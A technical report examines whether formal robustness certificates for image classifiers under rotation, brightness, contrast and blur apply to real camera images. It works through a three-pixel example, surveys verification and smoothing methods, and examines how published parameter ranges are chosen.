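# Do robustness certificates over image transformations cover real-world visual change?

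## What is a transformation certificate and how is it computed?

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network today, that assigns a picture a label such as "stop sign" or "runway". The label can change when the picture changes in ways that wouldn't matter to a person, such as a turn of a few degrees or a slight dimming. A transformation certificate is a mathematical proof that a particular network's label for a particular picture stays the same under every change within stated limits, such as every rotation up to 10 degrees either way. Such proofs are part of neural network verification, a field that has mostly studied tiny, independent changes to each pixel's value. Rotating or dimming a picture can change many pixels a great deal at once, so the older methods do not carry over directly.

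Much of the interest in these certificates comes from aviation and driving. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) want to verify networks that find the runway while an aircraft lands. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) examine how sensitive a runway classifier is to camera movement. Two engineering terms from these industries recur in this report. An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a system's makers intend it to work safely, such as daylight landings at listed airports. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

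### The statement that a certificate proves

A greyscale image is stored as an array of numbers, one per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. A colour image has three such arrays. A classifier turns the array into one score per label and outputs the label with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the other labels. A positive margin means the classifier outputs the correct label, and a margin near zero means a small change in the scores could change the output.

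Write T(x, k) for the image that results from applying a transformation to the image x with parameters k. For a rotation, k is an angle. For a combined change it is a list, say an angle, a contrast factor and a brightness offset. The parameter range B fixes the values that k may take, and the images T(x, k) for all k in B make up the transformation family of x. The certificate is then the statement

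for every k in B, the label of T(x, k) equals the label of x.

If the network labels x correctly, a certificate means that the smallest margin anywhere in the family is above zero. It covers only one image, so a second photograph of the same scene needs its own proof. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the proof over the stated range succeeds.

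Testing many values of k does not prove the statement. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an attacker who tries a million angles spaced evenly between 0 and 90 degrees. Even if the label stays the same at 30 and 30.00009 degrees, some angle in between could still change it. Running the network on every possible setting is a proof only when the number of settings is finite, as with shifts by whole pixels.

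### Three pixels and two parameters

A classifier small enough to check by hand shows what a proof involves. The image has three pixels, x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.2), and there are two labels. The margin is

m = x1 − x2 − 0.5·x3 − 0.15,

which on the unchanged image comes to 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.15 = 0.05, so the label is correct. Now multiply every pixel by a contrast factor a and add a brightness offset b. The pixels become 0.6a + b, 0.3a + b and 0.2a + b, and substituting them gives

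m = (0.6a + b) − (0.3a + b) − 0.5(0.2a + b) − 0.15 = 0.2a − 0.5b − 0.15.

The margin rises with contrast (a) and falls with brightness (b). Its minimum over any rectangle of settings is therefore at the corner with the lowest a and the highest b, so checking that corner is enough to verify the whole rectangle.

If only contrast varies, with a between 0.8 and 1.2 and b = 0, the worst case is a = 0.8, where the margin is 0.01, so the certificate holds. If only brightness varies, with b between −0.05 and 0.05 and a = 1, the worst case is b = 0.05, where the margin is 0.025, so this certificate also holds. But if both vary together over the same ranges, the margin at the corner (0.8, 0.05) is 0.16 − 0.025 − 0.15 = −0.015, and the label is wrong.

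The joint certificate fails over the wider contrast range because both changes reduce the same initial margin of 0.05. Lowering the contrast to 0.8 reduces it by 0.04, and raising the brightness reduces it by 0.025. Either change alone leaves a positive margin, but their combined reduction of 0.065 exceeds the initial margin. If a is kept between 0.9 and 1.1, the reductions are 0.02 and 0.025. The margin is then 0.005 at the worst combination of contrast and brightness, so the joint certificate holds.

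Even in this small example, a phrase like "brightness within 0.05" has no definite meaning without the exact formula. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) adds the brightness offset first and then multiplies by the contrast factor. This order gives the last certificate a margin of 0.0075 instead of 0.005 for the same numerical ranges. Mohapatra and colleagues also cut off values below 0 and above 1, as an image file would, but this makes no difference here because the pixels stay between 0.11 and 0.77.

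### Limits on every pixel

In a real network, the margin depends on k through many thousands of nonlinear units, so finding its exact minimum is usually impractical. Bound propagation software instead encloses the transformation family in a larger but simpler set of images and tries to prove that the margin is positive for every image in that set.

The crudest enclosure gives each pixel its own interval. In the earlier three-pixel image, with a between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between −0.05 and 0.05, the first pixel lies between 0.49 and 0.71, the second between 0.22 and 0.38, and the third between 0.13 and 0.27. The lowest margin that these intervals allow is 0.49 − 0.38 − 0.135 − 0.15 = −0.175, so the proof fails, although the true minimum is +0.005. It fails because the intervals include images in which the first pixel is at its darkest while the other two are at their brightest, and no single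 choice of a and b produces such an image. If each parameter's range is split into 37 equal parts, making 1,369 small rectangles, the interval method succeeds on every rectangle.

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced a tighter enclosure and a system, DeepG, that computes it. Each pixel gets a lower and an upper limit that are linear functions of the parameters. This preserves the link between pixels, so when the contrast falls, the limits on all the pixels fall together. A verifier then carries these limits through the network layer by layer. A weighted sum of linear limits is still linear. The most common nonlinear unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Where the input's sign is uncertain, the verifier bounds the ReLU's output between straight lines, which loses some precision. The verifier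 ends with a lower limit on the margin, and the certificate holds if that limit is positive throughout B.

Limits on the pixel values are easy to find for brightness and contrast, because each new value is computed by multiplication and addition from only the old value at the same place. Rotation is harder because it requires interpolation. To fill each pixel of the rotated image, the program reverses the rotation to find the matching point in the original, which usually falls between pixels. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four pixels around that point, giving more weight to the nearer ones. (DeepG applies contrast and brightness changes after interpolation.) As the angle grows, the point moves along an arc and the four weights change. Whenever the point crosses a grid line, a different set of four pixels is used. The resulting pixel value can rise, fall and change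 direction sharply within a few degrees, so a straight line can follow it closely only over a small range of angles.

DeepG handles such a curve in three steps, which Balunović and colleagues illustrate on one pixel of a handwritten digit as the angle φ runs from 0 to π/4 radians (45 degrees). It first samples several angles, in this example 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, where the pixel's values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. It then fits the line 1.07 − 0.90φ, which has the smallest average gap to the five points of any straight line that stays on or below them all. At other angles, though, the true curve may dip below this line.

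So the next step bounds the line's worst overshoot over the whole interval. This requires a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the gap between curve and line can change. If the gap at the midpoint of an interval is r and can change by at most L per radian, then it is at least r − L × (half the width) everywhere in that interval. Splitting the intervals where this estimate is worst tightens it. In the example, the search ends with an overshoot of 0.08 and a tolerance of 0.02. The last step lowers the line by their sum, to 0.97 − 0.90φ. Because of this correction, the line lies below the true pixel value at every angle in the interval, sampled or not. The choice of samples affects only how tight the bound is.

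Later work improved both the shape of the limits and the speed of computing them. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) replaced the single line on each side with several. At each point, the lower limit is the highest of one set of lines and the upper limit is the lowest of another, so the limits follow a curve more closely. The paper's implementation settled up to 32% more cases than existing tools. Durand and colleagues have since extended these piecewise-linear limits to homographies, the exact mappings between two views of a flat surface.

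In April 2026, Cohen and colleagues returned to single lines with Super-DeepG and reduced the computing time. They proved that the best line always touches at least one sampled point, so the program can try the points in turn without an optimisation solver. They also replaced the step-by-step search for the overshoot with a fine, uniform grid that a graphics processor handles in one pass. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the time per image for rotations up to 30 degrees fell from 211 seconds to 0.4. Part of that gain comes from hardware, because DeepG does not support graphics processors and ran on ordinary processors.

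### When the proof does not succeed

A positive lower limit on the margin proves robustness, and an actual transformed image with the wrong label disproves it. A negative lower limit, such as the −0.175 from the three-pixel intervals, leaves the question undecided, as Batten and colleagues stress.

On 100 MNIST digits with rotations up to 30 degrees, Super-DeepG certified 86 when it cut the range into 6-degree pieces and 98 when it cut it into 1-degree pieces. Those 98 were all the digits that the network classified correctly without rotation. The twelve additional images were therefore robust all along, but the coarser calculation was too loose to show it. The choice of tool matters at least as much. On one network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 65% of images for rotations up to 10 degrees, while FGV, a fast interval-based tool, certified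 no more than 23% however finely they cut the range. FGV does much better on networks trained to suit it, which this one was not.

An image without a certificate may still be misclassified after a transformation. Balunović and colleagues also tested MNIST digits under a joint change of scale, rotation, contrast and brightness. They certified 34% of the digits that the network originally classified correctly. An attack that tried 100 random settings on each of these correctly classified digits caused no misclassifications. The uncertified two thirds may all be robust, or some may fail at settings that 100 draws from a four-dimensional range missed.

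### The transformation as extra layers

Mohapatra and colleagues instead built a toolkit, Semantify-NN, that represents the transformation as one or more network layers in front of the classifier. The image x is a fixed part of these layers, so the only inputs are the transformation's parameters. A verifier built for ordinary pixel noise can then work on the enlarged network, which has one or two inputs instead of thousands. In the three-pixel example, the enlarged network takes a and b and outputs 0.2a − 0.5b − 0.15, so the link between the pixels is built in.

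Brightness and contrast changes fit this scheme exactly, even when pixel values are clipped to the range from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Let z = (1 + c)·x + b, where x is the original pixel value, c is the relative change in contrast and b is the change in brightness. Two ReLU units give the new pixel value as ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1). For z = 0.4 the result is 0.4, for z = 1.3 it is 1.3 − 0.3 = 1, and for any negative z it is 0.

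Rotation is again hard to bound. The weight with which one original pixel contributes to one output pixel is zero for most angles but can reach 1 within a very small range of angles, and straight lines drawn around such a spike are loose. Mohapatra and colleagues found that good results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 would require splitting the range of angles into about 40,000 pieces. Their method computes the limits of each unit for every piece, merges them, and builds a single straight-line enclosure for all the pieces. Combined with ordinary splits every half degree, this raised the average certified angle for a small CIFAR-10 network from 0.008 to 10.65 degrees. A grid search found wrong labels at 30.81 degrees on average, so the roughly 20 degrees in between remain undecided.

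Cutting the range preserves precision, and it can also be necessary for getting a certificate at all. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that when a verifier of this type certifies a set of images in a single pass, it also certifies every weighted average of those images. But a blend of several rotated copies of a picture can look like a member of another class. A single pass over a wide range would then have to prove something false, so it would fail even with better lines.

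Balunović and colleagues object to handling a transformation one operation at a time, because each operation adds slack. They implemented that approach and compared it with DeepG, which computes limits on the whole composition. For translations of up to a quarter of a pixel, the operation-by-operation limits certified 14% of images and DeepG's certified 90%. The comparison used their own implementation rather than Semantify-NN, which addresses part of the problem by merging pieces. Still, it suggests that the extra-layer approach, though convenient, gives looser limits for geometric changes.

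### Smoothing over parameters

Computing bounds through every layer becomes slow in large networks, and the bounds become loose. Randomized smoothing avoids this by using only the network's outputs. It builds a new classifier, g, from a base classifier, f. To label an image, g transforms it many times with randomly drawn parameters, runs f on each result, and returns the most common label.

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, draw the parameters from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Suppose that the winning label comes up with probability at least pA and every other label with probability at most pB. Then g keeps its label under every parameter shift up to the size

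r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. The idea is that shifting the input only slides the bell curve of drawn parameters sideways. If the winning label has a clear majority under the original curve, a short slide cannot take the majority away.

With brightness b as the only parameter, the three-pixel classifier has a margin of 0.05 − 0.5b, so f is right whenever b is below 0.1. If σ = 0.1, a random draw falls below 0.1 with probability 0.84. Then pA = 0.84, pB = 0.16, and the radius r is 0.1, exactly the offset at which the label flips. In practice, pA is unknown and has to be estimated from a finite number of draws, using a lower bound that allows for sampling error. If that bound is 0.82, the radius shrinks to about 0.09.

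The theorem requires that applying the transformation twice give the same image as applying it once with the parameters added. Brightness meets this condition, since adding 0.02 and then 0.03 is the same as adding 0.05. Gaussian blur also meets it if the parameter is the square of the blur radius. Contrast and brightness together do not quite meet it, because changing the contrast later rescales the earlier brightness offset, so Li and colleagues need an additional lemma to cover the pair. Rotation does not meet it, because rotating a digital image by 15 degrees twice gives a slightly different result from rotating it by 30 degrees once, as interpolation blends neighbouring pixels twice.

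There are two ways to fix this. Fischer and colleagues calculate a limit E on the pixel difference between the twice-rotated and the once-rotated image, then make the base classifier tolerate pixel changes up to E by adding an inner round of smoothing with pixel noise. Li and colleagues instead rotate the image to a series of sampled angles, smooth with pixel noise alone at each one, and obtain for each a radius within which the label stays the same. They then calculate how far the image at any intermediate angle can be from the nearest sampled image. If the largest such distance is smaller than the radius, the certificate covers every angle in the range. This method let them certify classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs that the limit-based tools of the time could not handle.

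### Three strengths of guarantee

Pixel bounds and extra layers both give deterministic proofs about the network itself. A smoothing guarantee is weaker. It holds only with high confidence, because pA and pB are estimated from random samples. It also applies to the vote g rather than the base classifier f, so a certificate for g does not protect a vehicle that runs f once per frame to save time.

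Fischer and colleagues distinguish distributional from individual guarantees, a difference that matters once a system is in use. A deployed system receives an image x′ that may already be rotated by an unknown angle, and the question is whether x′ gets the label that the unrotated original x would have had. Robustness around x′ is enough to show this for pixel noise, because the certified region around x′ contains x, but not for interpolated rotation, because rotating x′ back never exactly restores x. They class DeepG, among other methods, as giving a distributional guarantee, which is a success rate on test images that can be read as an expected rate for new images of the same kind. Their own individual guarantee is computed from x′ alone. It encloses all the originals that could have produced x′ and uses the worst interpolation error among them, which takes more computing time and gives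 looser results.

Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, settle for a statement about chance. They fix a probability distribution over the parameters and bound the probability that a random draw changes the label. The method treats the network as a black box and needs no vote. Let d be half the gap between the two highest class probabilities on the original image. If no class probability moves by as much as d, the label cannot change. So they draw parameters, record the largest movement Z for each draw, and use the inequality

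P(Z ≥ d) ≤ (mean of e^(tZ)) / e^(td),

which holds for every positive t. The true mean is unknown, and a sample average may come out too low. To guard against that they compute the bound 30 times with 200 draws each, keep the largest result and divide it by 0.9.

How safe this is depends on the assumption that the standard deviation of e^(tZ) is about as large as its mean. Under that assumption, the chance that the final figure is still too low is below (1/3)^30, which is negligible. If the standard deviation were ten times the mean, the same formula would only guarantee a chance below 0.55. When t is large, a few extreme draws can dominate the average, so the assumption should be checked in each application.

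A guarantee of this kind can hold even when the classifier is known to fail at some settings. In the three-pixel example, suppose a is drawn uniformly from 0.8 to 1.2 and b uniformly from −0.05 to 0.05. The settings with a negative margin form a triangle in one corner of the rectangle, covering about 2.8% of its area. The classifier is therefore robust with a probability of about 97% under that distribution, even though it mislabels the image at a = 0.8 and b = 0.05. A distribution with more weight near that corner would give a lower probability for the same classifier and image.

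## What must be true for a certificate to cover real images?

Every certificate in the previous section concerns images that a program computes from one stored photograph. When a cloud passes or the vehicle moves a metre forward, the light reaching the camera's sensor changes, and the new picture need not match any setting of a contrast factor or a rotation angle. A certificate therefore needs a further premise, about the world rather than the network, before it applies to camera images.

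### The containment premise

A certificate for a tested image x covers a new photograph y if y is exactly T(x, k) for some k in the certified range B. This almost never happens, because each photograph has its own sensor noise in thousands of pixels, and a formula with two or three parameters cannot reproduce it. A usable premise has to let every pixel differ from T(x, k) by up to some slack e. The matching distance between two images is the max-norm, the largest difference at any single pixel.

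Suppose that two conditions hold:

- Containment: for some k in B, the max-norm distance between y and T(x, k) is at most e.
- Certified slack: for every k in B and every pixel change d of max-norm at most e, the network gives T(x, k) + d the label of x.

Then the network gives y the label of x. To see this, take the k from the containment condition and let d = y − T(x, k). No entry of d is larger than e, so the certified slack applies to T(x, k) + d, which is y.

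The proof is short because the containment condition does nearly all the work, and no computation on the network alone can establish it. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, gave a version of it the name "necessary subset property": for a clean image and a really altered one, some member of the modelled set must lie within a distance δ of the altered one. They add that real changes are often practically impossible to write as equations. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, likewise argue that nobody can formally specify which images "mean the same" in general. Engineers are left with measurement. They can photograph a scene twice and search for the k that brings T(x, k) closest to the second photograph. The distance that remains is the residual,

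r(y) = the minimum over k in B of the max-norm distance between y and T(x, k),

and y is covered if r(y) is no larger than the certified slack.

The residual and the slack must use the same measure of distance. Wong and Kolter allow any measure and give mean squared error as an example, but an average can be small even when the error in one place is large. In an image of 1,000 pixels, a mean squared error of 0.00025 could come from an error of about 0.016 everywhere or from an error of 0.5 at one pixel. Even when a formula fits a visual change well on average, the network may react differently to the two. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, dropped a fog formula that matched their simulator's fog quite well (R² = 0.848) because their steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's.

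### A shadow on one pixel

In the three-pixel example, the image is x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.2), the classifier's margin is x1 − x2 − 0.5·x3 − 0.15, and the joint certificate holds for contrast factors a from 0.9 to 1.1 and brightness offsets b from −0.05 to 0.05. If a shadow removes a fifth of the first pixel's light, the camera records y = (0.48, 0.3, 0.2). The margin is then 0.48 − 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.07, so the classifier gets the label wrong.

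This does not contradict the certificate, because no contrast and brightness pair produces the shadowed image y. The last two pixels have not changed, which forces a = 1 and b = 0, but that setting would leave the first pixel at 0.6. The closest image in the certified family is (0.525, 0.255, 0.165), at a = 0.9 and b = −0.015, with a residual of 0.045. No setting gives a smaller residual, because the first two pixels differ by 0.3a in the family, which is at least 0.27, but by only 0.18 in y. These differences are at least 0.09 apart, so at least one of the two pixels must be off by 0.045 or more.

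Changing every pixel by up to e lowers the margin by at most e + e + 0.5e = 2.5e. The smallest margin in the family is 0.005, so the certificate still holds if each pixel changes by less than 0.005/2.5 = 0.002. This slack is just enough to cover the rounding when a camera stores brightness in 256 levels, but the shadow's residual is more than twenty times larger.

The same division works for any network whose scores have a known Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the general theorem that, for max-norm distances, the label cannot change within a radius equal to the margin divided by twice that constant. Estimating the constant by multiplying those of the individual layers takes little computation, but the estimate is typically far too large, which makes the radius far too small.

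A single slack for the whole family is also smaller than necessary at other settings, because the worst setting determines it. For example, a lighter shadow that removes only 5% from the first pixel gives the image (0.57, 0.3, 0.2). This image has the right label and a margin of 0.02, but its residual of 0.00375 exceeds the single slack of 0.002. At the closest setting, the margin is about 0.026, which allows a slack of about 0.01. A verifier that split the range into small pieces and computed a slack for each could therefore cover the light shadow. It still could not cover the heavy shadow, because the classifier mislabels that image.

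Trained networks can also tolerate very little pixel change on top of a transformation. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with this kind of set, a small pixel ball around every rotated and shifted version of an image. A network trained for rotations and shifts withstood a grid search over those settings on 82% of test images, but on 0% when the attack could also add imperceptible pixel noise. Another network, trained on noise, on rotations and shifts, and on both together, withstood the strongest combined attack on 35% of images, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 84% instead of 95%. These figures come from attacks, so the shares a verifier could certify may be even lower.

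An industrial project, *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026), came close to checking the whole argument. It verified an infrared wildfire detector for aircraft. A distant fire is almost a point, and the optics blur it over a few pixels in a way that varies between individual sensors. The manufacturer supplied a formula for this blur and validated it in the laboratory. Verifiers could not handle the formula, so the team trained a small network to approximate it and confirmed on held-out data that the approximation error was below the sensor's noise floor. Most certificates come without such a measurement. But the team treated the remaining error as negligible and did not add it to the verification problem as slack. An error below the noise floor is harmless only if the detector tolerates it at every setting, including those where the detector's score barely clears the alarm threshold.

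### How the real and certified images can overlap

Let R be the real variation set, which contains all the images a camera could record of the same scene under the changes that matter in use. Let C be the certified set, or the set someone is trying to certify, which consists of the transformation family plus any slack. The meaning of a proof or a counterexample depends on how R and C overlap.

If R lies entirely inside C, a successful proof covers every real change. A counterexample is harder to interpret, because it may come from a part of C that no camera would ever record. Ghalan and colleagues found such counterexamples for steering networks in CARLA, a driving simulator. They blended a clear image with a foggy or dark image from the same spot, at any strength from 0 to 1, and let the strength differ at each of 133 spots along a road. A network trained on clear, foggy, dark and low-sun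 images stayed in its lane in fog and at night, yet it failed certification for both. The analysis found actual patterns of strengths that pushed the average steering error to about 1.2 times the tolerance, so loose bounds did not cause the failures. But those patterns require the fog or darkness to vary from spot to spot in a specific harmful way, and the simulator renders each condition uniformly along the road. With one strength for the whole road, the network stayed within tolerance. The counterexamples are therefore false alarms in the simulator, but they may not be outdoors, because real fog can be patchy.

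False alarms are more obvious when C includes every possible array of pixels. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) and *VeriFlow* (2024) both report that a verifier searching this set for misclassified digits returned images of noise. Both also report that the counterexamples became recognisable when the search was restricted to images that fit a learned model of what digits look like.

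If instead C lies entirely inside R, every counterexample is a failure that a camera could record, but a proof covers only part of the real variation. The blur analysis by Refaeli and colleagues is close to this case, to the extent that its blur model is accurate. Of 2,011 background images from recorded flights, the verifier proved the property for 548, found counterexamples for 212 and ran out of time on the other 1,251.

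The team traces the counterexamples to particular background textures and uses them to guide retraining. This makes sense only because the blur model is close to the real sensor. A proof here does not cover a fire that already fills many pixels.

The images a hand-written formula produces usually overlap only partly with real ones. Contrast and brightness settings include some images that a change of exposure could produce, but they leave out the shadow. A proof then covers only the real images that lie in C, and someone has to judge whether a camera could have taken each counterexample. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) recommends such human checks and describes the mismatch between formal specifications and reality as common and often unavoidable. In an extreme case, the two sets barely overlap. Pautov and colleagues, for example, fill the empty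 corners of rotated images with black, but a tilted camera records no such corners. With a learned image generator, it can be hard even to tell how much the two sets overlap. Its internal variables typically have no physical meaning, so, as *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) points out, a guarantee over a range of them does not show which conditions it covers.

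### Why a larger pixel ball rarely works

C will contain R if we make it large enough. The simplest choice is a pixel ball, the set of all images within some max-norm distance of x. But the proof usually fails when the radius is large enough to guarantee that the ball contains R.

In the three-pixel example, a ball that contains the shadowed image needs a radius of 0.12. The margin can then fall by 2.5 × 0.12 = 0.3, from 0.05 to −0.25. The largest ball a proof could cover has a radius just under 0.02. Even a ball that contains only the family of contrast and brightness changes needs a radius of 0.11, which makes it unsafe although every change in the family is safe.

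Like the separate pixel intervals in the previous section, a ball has the weakness of ignoring the link between pixels. In the three-pixel example, a ball of radius 0.05 allows the margin to fall by 0.125, five times as much as a brightness change of the same size, and a photograph has many thousands of pixels. Ghalan and colleagues make the same objection to using balls for driving images, arguing that a ball large enough to contain a night-time image also contains images that no camera can form.

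Current methods work at much smaller radii than the shadow's change of 0.12, or about 31/255. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) evaluates certified training at 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and at 1/255 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Larger balls also make the calculation less precise, because interval limits widen at every layer. Durand and colleagues reject balls for camera motion because the resulting bounds are too loose to prove anything. Li and colleagues found that rotations and contrast changes also move the pixels too far for ordinary smoothing with pixel noise.

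A large ball may also contain images whose correct label is different. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced the bird in a photograph of a goldfinch with a pineapple. They then added random noise to the original, changing it by the same Euclidean distance, and the bird remained easy to see. A ball around the original that is large enough to include the noisy image therefore also includes the pineapple image.

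### A preserved label may be wrong

A certificate shows that a label is stable, not that it is correct. As Brau and colleagues note, a network that is confidently wrong about an image x stays wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. Certified accuracy on a test set does not count such images, but a system in use has no correct labels with which to identify them.

Even if the label of x is right, the right label may change within the range. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this on a digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% for pixel changes up to 0.4. They altered digits within that limit, some automatically and some by hand, to resemble other digits, and asked people to label the results. The network agreed with the people on 60% of the automatic alterations and 12% of the manual ones. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed that the network's label would stay the same even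 for images whose correct label had changed.

A transformation can change the correct label or remove the information needed to determine it. A 6 turned upside down is a 9. If a classifier reports whether a runway is visible, turning the camera far enough moves the runway out of the frame, and "visible" becomes the wrong answer. At a contrast factor of zero, every photograph becomes the same uniform grey, so no network can be certified down to zero on both a stop sign and a speed-limit sign that it labels correctly. These effects limit the useful parameter range however good the network is.

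Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy under any change within a pixel ball, provided that the true label is constant within the ball around every natural image and images with different labels lie at least two radii apart. A transformation certificate similarly requires the true label to stay the same across the whole family of transformations.

When the correct output varies with the parameter, the verified property must define how it varies. Refaeli and colleagues required that the detector's score never fall below its starting value as a fire's signal grows to twice its original strength. This requirement sounds obvious, but they proved it for only 1,134 of 2,011 images and found counterexamples for the other 877, about 44%.

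### From tested images to new scenes

The containment premise ties y to one tested image x. A photograph of a different junction, or of the same junction with a lorry parked in front of the sign, will normally be far from the family of every tested image. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Fijalkow (2019) argues that the main weakness of robustness verification is that it establishes robustness only around a finite set of examples.

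Statistics can bridge some of the distance. If the test images are independent random draws from the population of images that the system will meet, the certified accuracy measured on them is an estimate of the share of new images for which a certificate would also succeed. Mangal and colleagues point to Hoeffding's inequality for the error. With n test images and 95% confidence, the true share is at least the measured share minus √(3/(2n)). For the 500 images that Pautov and colleagues use in each experiment, the deduction is about 5.5 percentage points. For 100 images it is about 12. Getting it down to one point takes about 15,000 images. (The inequality is crude when the measured share is close to 100%. For 98 successes out of 100 it gives a lower limit of 86%, while an exact binomial calculation gives about 94%.)

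Independence is hard to achieve with driving or flight data. Ten thousand consecutive video frames show very few different scenes, and a summer sample is not a random draw from the whole year. The estimate also gives only a share of images and does not identify which new images are safe.

Alternatively, a system can run the certifier on each image as it arrives, and abstain or alert a person when the proof fails. The guarantee then applies to that specific image, but speed becomes a problem. Mangal and colleagues cite verifiers that needed up to five minutes per image on a small network, and even the 0.4 seconds that Super-DeepG takes for a handwritten digit is long for a camera that delivers 30 frames a second.

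Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the computationally heavy certificate with a quick check calibrated on a sample of images. For pixel noise on ImageNet, the check needs one run of the network, compared with 1,950 for smoothing, and approves 56% of images, compared with 70%. However, its guarantee holds only on average. At most a chosen share of future inputs, here 5%, will pass the check even though a perturbation has flipped their label. This requires the unperturbed inputs to be exchangeable with the calibration sample, meaning that they could have come from the same pool in any order. The guarantee does not hold for any particular image, class or subgroup, so if night scenes made up 5% of the inputs, the check could wrongly approve all of them and still meet its limit.

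## How are parameter ranges chosen, and can they be justified?

Transformation certificates are interpretable, as Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) note in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, but they cover only transformations that someone fixed in advance. If that person chose rotations of up to 10 degrees and the camera tilts by 12, the certificate does not apply.

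### Ranges in the published results

The table below lists parameter ranges from four papers that use randomized smoothing, including those by Fischer and colleagues and Li and colleagues from the first section. *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) also covers changes that have no simple formula, such as defocus blur, by training a second network to imitate them. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) computes numerically how fast the vote can shift as the parameters change.

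| Transformation | Range | Images | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | ±50° | MNIST | 97.4% | Li and colleagues |
| Rotation | ±10° | CIFAR-10 | 70.6% | Li and colleagues |
| Rotation | ±30° | CIFAR-10 | 63.6% | Li and colleagues |
| Rotation | ±30° | ImageNet | 30.4% | Li and colleagues |
| Rotation | ±30° | Restricted ImageNet | 50% | Fischer and colleagues |
| Brightness | ±0.4 | ImageNet | 70.0% | Li and colleagues |
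| Brightness | ±0.4 | ImageNet | 69% | Korzh and colleagues |
| Contrast | factor 0.6 to 1.4 | ImageNet | 68% | Korzh and colleagues |
| Contrast and brightness | ±40% and ±0.4 | ImageNet | 61.4% | Li and colleagues |
| Gaussian blur | squared radius up to 36 | ImageNet | 51.6% | Li and colleagues |
| Translation | up to 100 pixels | ImageNet | 50.0% | Li and colleagues |
| Translation | up to 56 pixels along each axis | ImageNet | 49% | Korzh and colleagues |
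| Defocus blur | radius up to 5 | CIFAR-10 | 25.0% | Hao and colleagues |

Small differences in this table mean little. Li and colleagues and Korzh and colleagues each tested on 500 images, so a score near 70% has a sampling error of about 4 percentage points either way.

For large photographs, Fischer and colleagues estimated the worst interpolation error from ten random angles instead of bounding it over all angles. Their 50% on Restricted ImageNet, an easier subset with ten classes, is therefore formally guaranteed only against random attacks. The same is true of their best score on the full ImageNet, 16% at 30 degrees. The 30.4% of Li and colleagues covers every angle in the range.

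These scores date from 2020 to 2023. More recently, in 2026, Cohen and colleagues certified 65% with Super-DeepG for rotations up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues had measured 62.5% for the original DeepG. The two figures come from different networks, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much the tool improved.

The papers give few reasons for their ranges. Li and colleagues made every setting at least as strong as those of the methods they compared against. They also argue that such changes preserve meaning, since a picture of a car still shows a car after a 10-degree rotation. Fischer and colleagues simply limit the attacker to 90 degrees on MNIST and 30 degrees elsewhere. Hao and colleagues call their radius "preset", and Korzh and colleagues call their range "fixed". Only the car example refers to anything outside the benchmark, and it concerns what people can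 recognise after a rotation rather than how far cameras tilt.

### Do ranges follow earlier papers and easy proofs?

There is good evidence that researchers copy parameter ranges from each other, and they may also choose ranges that their tools can certify. For every transformation that both papers cover, Hao and colleagues use essentially the same ranges as Li and colleagues, such as rotations of 50 degrees on MNIST and 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, and translations of 20 pixels on CIFAR-10. They also use the CIFAR-10 ranges for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more classes. Researchers need common settings to compare methods, but those settings are not evidence of how much images vary in real camera use.

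A paper can also copy a score but report it for a different range. Li and colleagues give an upper limit of 49.37% for Semantify-NN on CIFAR-10 at 30 degrees. Hao and colleagues list the same figure at 10 degrees, where Semantify-NN might well do better.

The ranges are also set in pixels, which is another sign that they do not come from cameras. Li and colleagues use a blur radius of up to 6 pixels on both MNIST digits, where it is 21% of the 28-pixel width, and ImageNet crops, where it is under 3% of the 224-pixel width. Their translation range for CIFAR-10 allows shifts of up to 20 pixels in images that are 32 pixels wide.

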